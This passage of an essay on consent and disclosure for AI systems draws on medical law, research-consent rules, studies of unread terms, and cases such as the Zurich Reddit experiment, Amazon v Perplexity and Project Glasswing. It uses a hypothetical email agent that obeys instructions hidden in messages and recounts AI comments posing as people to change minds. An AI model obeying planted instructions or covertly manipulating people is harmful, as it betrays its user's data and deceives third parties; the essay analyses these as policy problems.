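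The importing country has 270 days to approve the shipment, refuse it, set conditions or ask for more information. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain, and it can require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it. If the country doesn't reply, that doesn't count as consent. Until 2016, by contrast, American chemical law let a company start production if the EPA did nothing for 90 days.

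Here the state decides whether to consent. A smallholder next to the first field gets no individual choice, although the treaty requires governments to consult the public under their own laws. This is hard to avoid with pollen, because she can't refuse it on her own once her neighbour has planted the seed. A national authority also has scientists and some bargaining power, which she lacks. But it may care more about export earnings than about her, and it wouldn't learn from the exporter's notice that she exists.

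The procedure also has large gaps. Modified grain shipped for food, animal feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure, in which governments mainly share information through an online database. The United States, a major exporter of modified crops, has not joined the treaty.

A similar rule for AI would work reasonably well for the countries where a company sells its product. The mail company would notify the Brazilian authorities before offering the agent to customers in Brazil. The rule would work less well for a Brazilian who receives a reply from an Irish customer's agent, because no product has entered Brazil. For organisms that cross a border by themselves, the Protocol separately requires a government that learns of a release likely to do significant harm in another country to tell that country. A similar warning about the email agent would probably come after the messages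 had arrived.

### Place, use, exposure or state

Each of these regimes describes effects in a different unit, and the choice determines who is easy to overlook.

| Regime | Unit | What it would cover for the email agent | Whom or what it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | A project in a place | A data centre and the people who live near it | Correspondents, who could live anywhere |
| REACH | A use under stated conditions | Drafting replies for approval, or sending them unsupervised | How many people each use reaches |
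| US chemical notice | Exposure | Messages handled, people reached and faults expected | Anyone harmed in a way that nobody has tested for |
| Cartagena Protocol | An importing state | The countries where the company offers the agent | Particular groups within a country |

Place is a good unit for describing who a data centre will affect, because a data centre has an address, a grid connection and neighbours, but it is a poor unit for the people who email the mail company's customers, who have nothing else in common. Exposure probably suits them best, because the company can estimate how many messages from outsiders the agent will read, and how many it will answer without approval, before it knows who those people are.

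## How much must people be told for their consent to count?

In medicine, consent counts if the patient had the information that would matter to her decision, which is much less than all the doctor knows. Courts have disagreed about whether the medical profession, a reasonable patient, or the particular patient decides what matters. Researchers who store blood samples for future studies have a harder problem, because nobody can describe those studies yet. Their solutions suit AI agents better than the rules for surgery do. But all these rules work best when people take in what they are told, and studies suggest that they often don't.

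### What a doctor must tell a patient

Under the oldest standard, a doctor must tell patients whatever doctors customarily tell them. Most American courts that had considered the question still used some version of this rule in 1972, when the D.C. Circuit rejected it in *Canterbury v Spence*. The patient was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with shoulder pain. His surgeon planned to remove part of several vertebrae and didn't mention the risk of paralysis, which the surgeon estimated at about 1%. The patient developed paralysis soon after the operation.

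The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell patients. A doctor testifying about the custom might be giving only a personal opinion, and a general habit of silence might be mistaken for a considered practice. Even if a real custom existed, relying on it would let doctors control what patients know, although the choice of treatment belongs to the patient. The judges also declined to require "full" disclosure, since no doctor can discuss every remote risk and few patients need to hear them all.

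Under their own test, a doctor must mention any risk that a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably consider important when deciding. Severity counts as well as probability, so a doctor may have to mention even a very small chance of death. The doctor may not have to mention the ordinary risk of infection, because most people already know about it. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment.

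The judges did not require doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would have thought important, because a doctor could hardly know that. They also worried about relying on an injured patient's testimony that a warning would have changed his mind, because he would be guessing and the injury might influence his guess. They therefore asked what a prudent person in his position would have decided if warned.

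The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). It kept the reasonable-patient test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would probably consider it significant. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician had a policy of not mentioning this risk because women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which is strong evidence that the information was material.

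The lower courts had concentrated on the much smaller chance of a grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court answered that the complication is itself an emergency, with serious risks to the mother, and that no one can judge from percentages alone whether a risk is material. The patient's hoped-for benefits and her alternatives also matter. A doctor doesn't meet the duty by "bombarding" her with technical information or routinely asking for a signature, and a patient who prefers not to hear about the risks may say so.

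The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited the duty to discuss alternatives. A cardiologist hadn't offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man who had no clear diagnosis and was not in pain when she saw him. He died the day after leaving hospital. The court held that doctors need only discuss the treatments they consider reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. Professional opinion therefore still determines which alternatives a patient must be told about, even though the patient's needs determine which risks must be disclosed.

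These cases govern health care, not software, but their standards would require different disclosures about the email agent, which sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a message. If industry custom set the standard, the mail company could probably disclose very little. If the standard were what a reasonable customer would want to know, the company would have to tell her that the agent might send her private emails to a stranger, even if this were rare. The *Montgomery* test would require more for a customer who is a therapist or is hiding from a violent former partner, if the company knew or should have known about her situation.

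A doctor learns such things by talking to the patient. The mail company doesn't talk to its customer, but it could ask her at sign-up whether she handles other people's confidential information. It shouldn't search her mailbox for the answer before she has agreed to let software read it. If the *McCulloch* rule applied, the company's engineers could decide that an agent that only drafts replies wasn't a reasonable alternative, and never mention it. That would be hard to defend, because software companies have no established profession whose judgement a court could check.

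### Consent to uses that nobody has chosen yet

Unlike a surgeon, who can describe the operation beforehand, a hospital that stores blood can't describe a study that someone will design in ten years. The mail company likewise can't describe the emails its agent will write next spring. Researchers use four kinds of consent, which differ in how much they settle at the start.

| Kind of consent | What a research participant agrees to | A version for the email agent |
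|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study, described in advance | The customer approves each reply |
| Broad | A described range of future studies | The customer lets the agent answer certain kinds of message |
| Dynamic | Each new study, when researchers plan it | The agent asks before it starts a new kind of task |
| Open | Unrestricted research use and publication, with no promise of privacy | The customer permits any action on any message |

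American rules for federally supported research, known as the Common Rule, permit broad consent for storing and reusing identifiable information and samples. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.116* (2019) requires researchers to give each person:

1. The foreseeable risks and expected benefits, how far the records will stay confidential, and the right to refuse or stop without penalty. Where relevant, they must also mention commercial profit and whole genome sequencing.
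2. A general description of the types of research, clear enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies that follow.
3. The information or samples that researchers might use, whether they might share them, and the types of institution that might do the research.
4. How long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely.
5. A warning that she won't hear about specific studies and might have refused some of them, unless the researchers plan to give her the details.
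6. A warning that she may not receive medically relevant results, unless she is certain to receive them.
7. Whom to contact about her rights, the storage and use of her material, or any harm.

These items mostly cover categories. None covers the number of people the research will involve, although the rules for ordinary consent include the approximate number of participants where appropriate. Under the fifth item, people are told that they may be agreeing to something they would dislike, which is unusually frank. The mail company could use almost the same sentence: "The agent will sometimes send replies that you would not have approved."

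An ethics board can't drop any of the seven items, and if someone refuses broad consent, the board can't later waive consent for storing or reusing the same material. Investigators therefore have to keep a record of refusals with the data for years. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* page says the university doesn't plan to offer the option, partly because investigators would need a sophisticated tracking system. A mail company could record its own customers' refusals much more easily.

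The GDPR requires consent to be "specific", which seems to rule out consent to research that nobody has planned. In April, the board of European data protection regulators published draft guidelines on how this kind of "broad consent" can comply (EDPB, 2026). Researchers can name a field, such as oncology or criminology, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments from genetic research, but "scientific research" alone is not enough. When a project takes shape, they must check that it falls within that field and within what participants would reasonably expect. If it doesn't, they should ask participants for consent again.

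The EDPB also expects safeguards to make up for the missing detail. In its main example, a network of university hospitals asks patients to consent to research in a list of medical disciplines. An independent ethics committee approves each project, a website describes it, and patients can sign up for a newsletter. If the network adds a discipline, it asks patients whether they agree. It collects data from a patient's treatment for five years, then asks for consent again at her next visit, though it may keep using the older data for a further set period.

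Since 5 February 2026, Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has set conditions for consent to an "area of scientific research". Such consent can be valid if researchers can't yet fully identify their purposes, if asking for it in this way fits recognised ethical standards, and if people can agree to only part of the research where its purposes allow. The conditions themselves don't include an expiry date or an oversight body, which leaves much to the ethical standards in each field.

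The British definition of scientific research includes commercial technological development that can reasonably be described as scientific. A developer that studies recordings of its agent at work might qualify, but a mail company that only runs the agent for its customers would not. The company could still use the same method. Its request might read: "For 12 months, the agent may answer messages about deliveries and appointments. It will ask you before answering anything about health, money or legal matters." The customer would then know roughly what to expect without seeing the future emails.

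Dynamic consent gives people more control but takes more of their time. The EDPB considers it most suitable for long projects in which researchers have regular contact with participants. If an AI agent handled 40 messages a day and asked for approval each time, its user would probably start pressing "approve" without looking. Asking only about new kinds of task would be more bearable, provided the company defined "new" in advance.

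Open consent is the least restrictive form of consent. *From genetic privacy to open consent* (2008), by Lunshof, Chadwick and colleagues, describes it with the Personal Genome Project as its example. Volunteers in the project let researchers publish their genomes and health information. The project doesn't promise anonymity, warns volunteers that others may identify them, and makes them pass an exam before they join. The exam makes this approach more defensible than a blanket permission for an AI agent. But a genome volunteer mainly exposes herself and her relatives, while an email customer could expose everyone who writes to her.

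### What has the customer agreed to?

Suppose a customer accepts an agent that will "manage your correspondence", and a month later it tells her landlord that she is moving out. She agreed to let it answer her landlord's emails, but she might reasonably say she never agreed to end her tenancy.

Philosophers point out that people consent to an act under a description. Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* that someone can consent to an act described in one way and not to the same act described in another, even if both descriptions are true. For example, "answering an email" and "giving up a flat" could both describe sending the same message. More detail can always be added to a description, so nobody could meet a demand for complete specificity.

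Manson and O'Neill think that consent waives particular norms that would otherwise forbid an act, such as those against cutting someone open or reading her letters. The description of the act need only be specific enough to show which norms she is waiving. For an AI agent that handles a customer's email, this could produce a fairly short list: reading private mail, sending it to the model's developer, writing in the customer's name, making binding promises and spending her money. She could permit the first three and refuse the others.

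The approach works less well for an agent with open-ended powers. The company could ask for permission to do "anything you could do yourself", which seems to waive nearly every norm at once. Manson and O'Neill partly answer this problem by also requiring communication that the listener can follow and assess. A customer can't properly assess such a request without some idea of what the agent is likely to do. It would be more honest to present the request as something like a power of attorney, with named powers and an end date.

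Many people in clinical trials understand little of what researchers tell them, which, on the usual view, makes their consent invalid. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) respond that disclosure and understanding are required for different reasons, so the two requirements don't have to cover the same information. On their view, a person must understand that she is being asked for permission, that she can refuse, and what she is permitting. The researcher must disclose more than this, because withholding relevant information is a way of improperly controlling her decision.

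On this view, a customer who ignores a clear warning about hidden instructions may still have given valid consent. If the company had concealed the fault, her consent would be in doubt. And if she thinks the agent only drafts replies when it also sends them, she hasn't understood what she is permitting, however good the notice was. Companies might exploit this distinction by publishing long documents and treating their duty as done. To prevent that, the company should put the few facts she must understand on the screen where she agrees, and check that she has understood them.

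Even if a person understands a request for consent, somebody has to decide how far her permission extends. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) concludes that this depends on certain evidence about how to interpret her, rather than on what she intended or successfully communicated. Letting her intentions alone set the scope would be hard on the other party, who can't see them. The Common Rule similarly refers to the studies a reasonable person would expect, and European regulators refer to participants' reasonable expectations.

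For the email agent, the evidence would include the wording on the button, the settings the customer chose, the company's advertising and how she has used the agent. If every advertisement showed the agent rearranging meetings, a line in clause 40 about "any action on your behalf" would be weak evidence that she wanted it to end her tenancy. It would be weaker still if the company's records showed that almost nobody opened the page containing clause 40.

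*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents carry digital credentials showing whom they act for and what they may do. Software would also turn a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that others can audit. These measures could stop an agent from opening a folder or making a payment without permission. They would help less with the email to the landlord, because the agent had permission to write to him and the problem was what it wrote.

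Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, they argue that a person can agree to a developer's initial use of her data but can't meaningfully agree to the many outputs that her data might later make possible. Their argument is about generative AI trained on personal data, and it is weaker when applied to agents. It is hard to remove the influence of someone's data from a trained model, whereas a customer can switch off an agent, although she can't recall the messages it has already sent.

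### How much do people read and understand?

The best evidence on understanding comes from clinical trials, where researchers usually have to explain the study before anyone joins. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants or their parents. They calculated the share who understood each part of the consent:

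| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| That they could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| That they were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% |
| That chance decided which treatment they got | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. Results varied widely between studies, and some researchers questioned people years after they had agreed, so forgetting probably explains part of the shortfall. But Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a later review, also found limited understanding.

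People often overestimate how well they understand what they agree to. In the 2025 study *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said they understood a form that asked separately about several uses of their data. But for each use, between 9.8% and 16.4% of patients later gave an account that didn't match their signed form, mostly by leaving out something they had agreed to. A company will therefore learn very little about what its customers understand by asking whether they feel informed.

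Better writing can help people understand consent forms. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, randomly gave 334 American adults one of three forms for the same stroke drug trial and asked them to imagine joining it. The original form had 21 pages and 7,080 words. The medium form had 14 pages, with simpler words, tables and timelines, and the short form had three pages. Readers of the original answered 65.7% of 14 questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for the medium form and 69.3% for the short one.

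Readers of the short form scored about the same as readers of the original, which had more than five times as many words, but were more likely to want further information about the procedures. Across all three groups, 95% felt well informed. The participants were survey volunteers, not patients, and knew that the researchers were testing comprehension. Timers on each page also encouraged them to read the whole form.

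Most people who click "I agree" on a website have no such encouragement. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. At that rate, between 500 and 1,000 of the mail company's 500,000 customers would open its terms. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran experiments on contract terms for the UK government, reports other estimates as high as roughly 20%.

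In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Most (74%) skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that needed about half an hour. Everyone saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, long enough to read perhaps 240 words. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 98% missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms.

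The few who refused had spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted. Reading the terms may have led them to refuse, or cautious people may read more. Either way, the company could put its most important clause on page 12 and be fairly sure that almost no customer would see it.

Simplifying the notice may not solve this. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested techniques that lawmakers and consumer groups recommend, as well as boxes warning of the least expected uses of data. They built a fake online survey, apparently for research on sexually transmitted diseases, that asked people about risky sexual behaviour (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*). Each person saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. None of the simplification techniques helped people understand the policy or changed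 their behaviour (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, 2016).

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the stroke trial experiment, because Emanuel and colleagues pushed people to read and then tested what they had learned, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents could ignore the notice, as people normally do. A clearer form also didn't significantly change how many people said they would join the stroke trial. Good drafting seems to help people who are already reading, but it doesn't get many others to read.

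### The case against mandated disclosure

Some scholars conclude that lawmakers should largely stop relying on disclosure. The best-known version of this argument is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), which covers medical consent as well as loans, software and privacy. Lawmakers like disclosure rules because they cost the government little and offend few people. But each new notice leaves people with less attention for the others, and most people would rather not study a complicated decision. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

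Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure rules often hurt the people they are supposed to help, for example by letting lawmakers put off more effective rules. This harm matters most for AI agents. A mail company that has published a complete list of its agent's faults may feel less pressure to fix them, and if something goes wrong, it can point out that the customer agreed. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to decide which problems need a serious response and then find one that works. Ben-Shahar (2017) gave the US Congress similar advice on data privacy and predicted that simpler notices wouldn't change how companies behave either.

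Critics think Ben-Shahar and Schneider go too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, says in its subtitle that the best design for disclosure is still to be determined. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, a 2023 review of 20 studies comparing electronic consent with paper forms, provides evidence for this more hopeful view. Some studies found better understanding with the electronic version, others found no significant difference, and none found worse understanding.

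A disclosure can also protect people who never read it. Most of Google's users presumably hadn't read its terms closely, but the judge in the 2013 Gmail case did, and used their vagueness against the company. Journalists and regulators can do the same. This is a reason to publish detailed information where experts can find it, but it doesn't show that customers have agreed to everything in a document that a lawyer could understand.

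Millum and Bromwich's distinction suggests another reply. If concealing a fault is wrong because it manipulates the customer's choice, the company should disclose the fault even if few people will understand the warning. Low comprehension scores are then a reason not to treat a signature as proof of understanding, but they don't justify silence. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are more persuasive about rules that rely entirely on the customer to protect herself. If hardly anyone reads the warning that an agent may forward medical letters, blocking forwarding by default will protect far more people than a clearer warning.

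A default can still leave room for choice. The agent could begin by only drafting replies, and ask the customer for permission to send them when she first tries to use that feature. She would then make a small, concrete decision after seeing some of the agent's work. This is closer to the conversation the court wanted in *Montgomery* than a page of terms at sign-up is, though the company would still have to describe the risk honestly.

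### What other people's consent reveals

Even when some people's consent is fully informed, it can affect others who refused. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, describe how a company can learn a pattern from the few people who disclose something and apply it to everyone else. They call this the "tyranny of the minority". The American retailer Target studied the purchases of women who had joined its baby registry and given their due dates. It could then use other customers' purchases to estimate which of them were pregnant, without asking them.

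The mail company could do something similar. Suppose 10,000 of its 500,000 customers say they have diabetes and let the company study their mail. It might find that people with diabetes tend to get messages from certain pharmacies and clinics at certain intervals. It already handles the sender and time of every message to deliver the mail, so it could look for the same pattern among the other 490,000 customers. It might then be able to infer that a customer has diabetes even if that customer had refused to let software read their messages.

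The inference would sometimes be wrong, and a wrong guess about someone's health can also harm her. European law generally treats a guess about an identifiable person as her personal data, so the company would need a legal basis for making it. But a more detailed notice to the 10,000 volunteers would not protect the other customers or the correspondents whom nobody had asked. A binding rule against inferring health conditions from delivery records would protect them better, however many of the volunteers agreed to the study.

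## What should non-users and infrastructure operators be told?

People who never signed up for an AI system have no terms to decline, so a notice helps them only if it arrives while they can still act. A correspondent can ask for a human reply, a website can block a visitor, a water company can disconnect old equipment, and a town can vote against a data centre. In the cases below, most of the people affected found out too late to do any of this, or heard something too general to act on.

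### An experiment on a debating forum

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to take part in these arguments (Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025). Their accounts posted 1,783 comments (The Decoder, *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*). The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", which posters award to comments that changed their minds.

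Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment beforehand, and the forum bans AI-written comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the false identities used, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so the experiment used people's data as well as trying to change their opinions. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

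A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan. A spokeswoman said the forum study was one of four in a project on reducing political polarisation (Ho, 2025, Washington Post). The committee advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers later admitted breaking the forum's rules.

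The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025, after it had ended. At first the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that within days the university promised to investigate and to review its assessment processes, and the researchers decided not to publish. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit said it hadn't known about the experiment, and its chief lawyer was considering legal action.

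The researchers were right that labelling every comment would have prevented them from testing how AI persuades people who think they are talking to a human. But they could have given notice without labelling each comment. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. If the moderators had agreed, the forum could have announced that some comments over the next four months would come from AI, and let members opt out. The notice would have made people more suspicious and the results somewhat less realistic. The moderators might also have refused, which would have been a good reason to run the study with volunteers elsewhere.

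Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, condemn the experiment but do not reject all experiments on online communities. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks.

### A label on the reply

A similar experiment in the EU would probably be exempt from the AI Act's rule on disclosing AI, but the email agent is not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, although research ethics and data protection law still apply to them.

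Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers systems already on the market. The guidelines mention agents that manage correspondence, and say that an agent must also disclose whom it acts for. This additional requirement has a weaker legal basis, because the guidelines aren't binding and Article 50 only requires that people know they are dealing with an AI.

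The agent could begin each email it writes for a customer called Maria Byrne with the line "An AI system wrote this reply for Maria Byrne." Neither a clause in the mail company's terms nor a vague reference to an "assistant" would be enough. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms.

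The guidelines require a label when the agent sends a message and Maria merely could have stepped in, but not when she properly reviews the draft and sends it herself. Her doctor might therefore get an unlabelled reply on Monday and a labelled one on Tuesday, although the agent read his letter both times. A patient whom the doctor mentions gets no notice, because the agent never writes to her.

A label at first contact reaches the person affected and identifies whose agent he is dealing with. But by the time he sees it, the agent has read his first message and may have passed the text to the model's developer. The label can only help him be more careful in later emails.

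A notice before launch could prevent this, but it would be hard to deliver. If each of the 500,000 customers had 100 contacts, the mail company would have to send 50 million warnings, many of them to people who would never hear from the agent. The company would do better to consult medical associations, tenants' groups and other mail services while it could still change the product. They might persuade it to keep the agent away from clinic letters, for example. Individual correspondents would still need the label, which would be more useful if it also explained how to reach Maria without going through the agent.

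### When the agent visits a website

Website operators have less protection because Article 50 is about informing people. The guidelines exclude exchanges between AI systems that aren't meant to reach people, and an agent that only browses a shop's pages probably wouldn't have to identify itself either.

Amazon sued the American AI company Perplexity over this kind of visit in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it didn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity had declined to send a "user-agent string", a short text that identifies software to a website. The string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

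Amazon said Perplexity's assistant worsened the shopping experience and weakened privacy, and that AI traffic forced it to filter out false ad views before billing advertisers (EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*). Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Both could be right, since a label on AI traffic that helps Amazon bill advertisers correctly also helps it shut out a rival.

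On 9 March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's systems. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given permission, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the main American anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

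The opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) describes how Perplexity's assistant sends screenshots of the browser to the company's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The court decided that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The case has gone back to the lower court. The ruling is about access under anti-hacking law, so it doesn't settle whether an agent ought to identify itself.

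Amazon knew about the product in advance, so a general announcement would have added nothing. Amazon wanted to recognise individual visits, which is disclosure at the named level. Perplexity could also have estimated how many visits to expect and explained which screenshots would leave the user's computer. Labelling the visits carried a risk for Perplexity, because Amazon could use the label to block them all. Companies that make agents will have little reason to identify their products unless large platforms accept some limit on blocking them. The email agent could face the same problem if other mail services rejected every message with an AI label.

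### Warning the people who keep software running

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company didn't plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some had already been using it for weeks. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the public first heard of the model about two weeks before the announcement, when Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post.

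Anthropic gave the most specific warnings to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (May 2026) describes how Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces a flaw, checks that it is real and reports it privately to the maintainer. The convention is to wait 90 days before publishing the flaw, so that people have time to install a fix. Some maintainers also asked for unchecked reports, while others asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

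By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of these reports and fixed 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported. Anthropic had sent most of the reports without having an outside firm check them, so some may be false alarms. The maintainers knew which program had which flaw, but many lacked the time to repair it. A more detailed report would help with that only if it included a fix.

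Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior US government officials, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants, banks and other essential services. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still couldn't use the model, although the National Security Agency could (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). By June, CISA was apparently about to get access, according to Defense One (2026). In late April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave staff of a House committee one of the first such briefings for lawmakers (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026).

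Europe had to wait longer for access. EU officials were still pressing for it in May, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Late that month the vice-president of the European Central Bank said the euro area's banks were broadly unprepared, and CPO Magazine reports that most had no advance access. In July the central bank asked large banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with such models (Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026)), so many had to plan without having tried Mythos.

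Water and gas suppliers were in an even weaker position, since many struggle to update old technology. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) noted that the first group included few firms specialising in infrastructure security. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations and acknowledged that power, water and healthcare hadn't been well represented. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Developers rarely publish estimates of how many third parties could be affected, though Anthropic doesn't show how it calculated this one. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models.

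A small waterworks needs to know when other people will get similar tools, which kinds of equipment are most exposed, how many fixes to expect, and what to disconnect in the meantime. It doesn't need the details of an unfixed flaw, which would be dangerous to circulate. Anthropic could have sent a notice like this through CISA and industry associations on launch day. CISA might not have been able to handle the questions, though, because it had lost more than a third of its staff.

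Secrecy also makes the warning hard to check. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something odd in the figures on fixes and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. The same difficulty came up in December, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. A bank can still act on the public statement, which recommends moving sooner to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses, but it has to take the companies' word for how urgent the move is.

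### What neighbours learn about a data centre

A data centre's neighbours are easy to identify, but in the United States the information they need is usually spread across several sources. A zoning application gives the site and size of the building, and an air permit lists generators or turbines and limits their emissions. The power company and the water supplier know how much electricity and water the data centre has requested, but they may not publish those figures.

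In 2021 The Oregonian, a newspaper, asked The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, how much water Google's data centres used there. The city sued to withhold the figure as a trade secret, but agreed to release it after 13 months. Residents did not learn until then that the data centres had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total water use.

Confidentiality agreements can hide even the company's name. In 2018 officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved tax breaks worth more than $10 million for a data centre company called Sharka. Residents later learned that it belonged to Google. Companies say they need secrecy while they compare sites and negotiate for land, which is reasonable early on. Secrecy is much harder to justify once a council is about to vote, because councillors who signed an agreement can't discuss the main facts with the people they represent.

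A permit can also come too late to inform neighbours in advance. Elon Musk's AI company xAI began running gas turbines at its Memphis data centre in 2024 without an air permit, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. The county held a public hearing in April 2025 and approved 15 turbines in July. By then, aerial images from the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the permit, had shown more than 30 on the site. The permit gave exact figures for the approved turbines, but neighbours had already been breathing the exhaust for about a year.

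Newer rules fill some of these gaps. Since 2024, EU data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts have had to report their energy and water use every year. The public can see only combined totals in the European database, and operators can withhold a site's figures as trade secrets. A 2025 Texas law requires customers who want 75 megawatts or more to tell the power company if they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, so that the company doesn't plan for the same data centre twice. California legislators passed a bill that year requiring data centres to give their water supplier an estimate of their water use before applying for a business licence, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Legislators in several states have also proposed limits on confidentiality agreements.

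Neighbours of a data centre most need to know its peak demand, which yearly totals can hide. A centre that uses little water over a year may use a great deal on the hottest afternoons, when the town's wells are lowest. Before a vote, residents should have the expected peak demand for water and power, the number of generators, how often they will run, and the name of the company accountable for those figures.

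### Who can speak for people too numerous to ask?

Someone who already represents the group can speak for it, as the Reddit moderators might have done. The moderators knew the forum's rules and could have answered within days. But they were unelected volunteers, and they couldn't consent to deception on behalf of each person who posted. Representatives may also have their own interests. Amazon spoke up for shoppers' privacy while defending its advertising business, and a council may care more about tax revenue than about the people living beside the turbines. A representative is more credible if the group can replace her and if she is free to tell members what she has learned.

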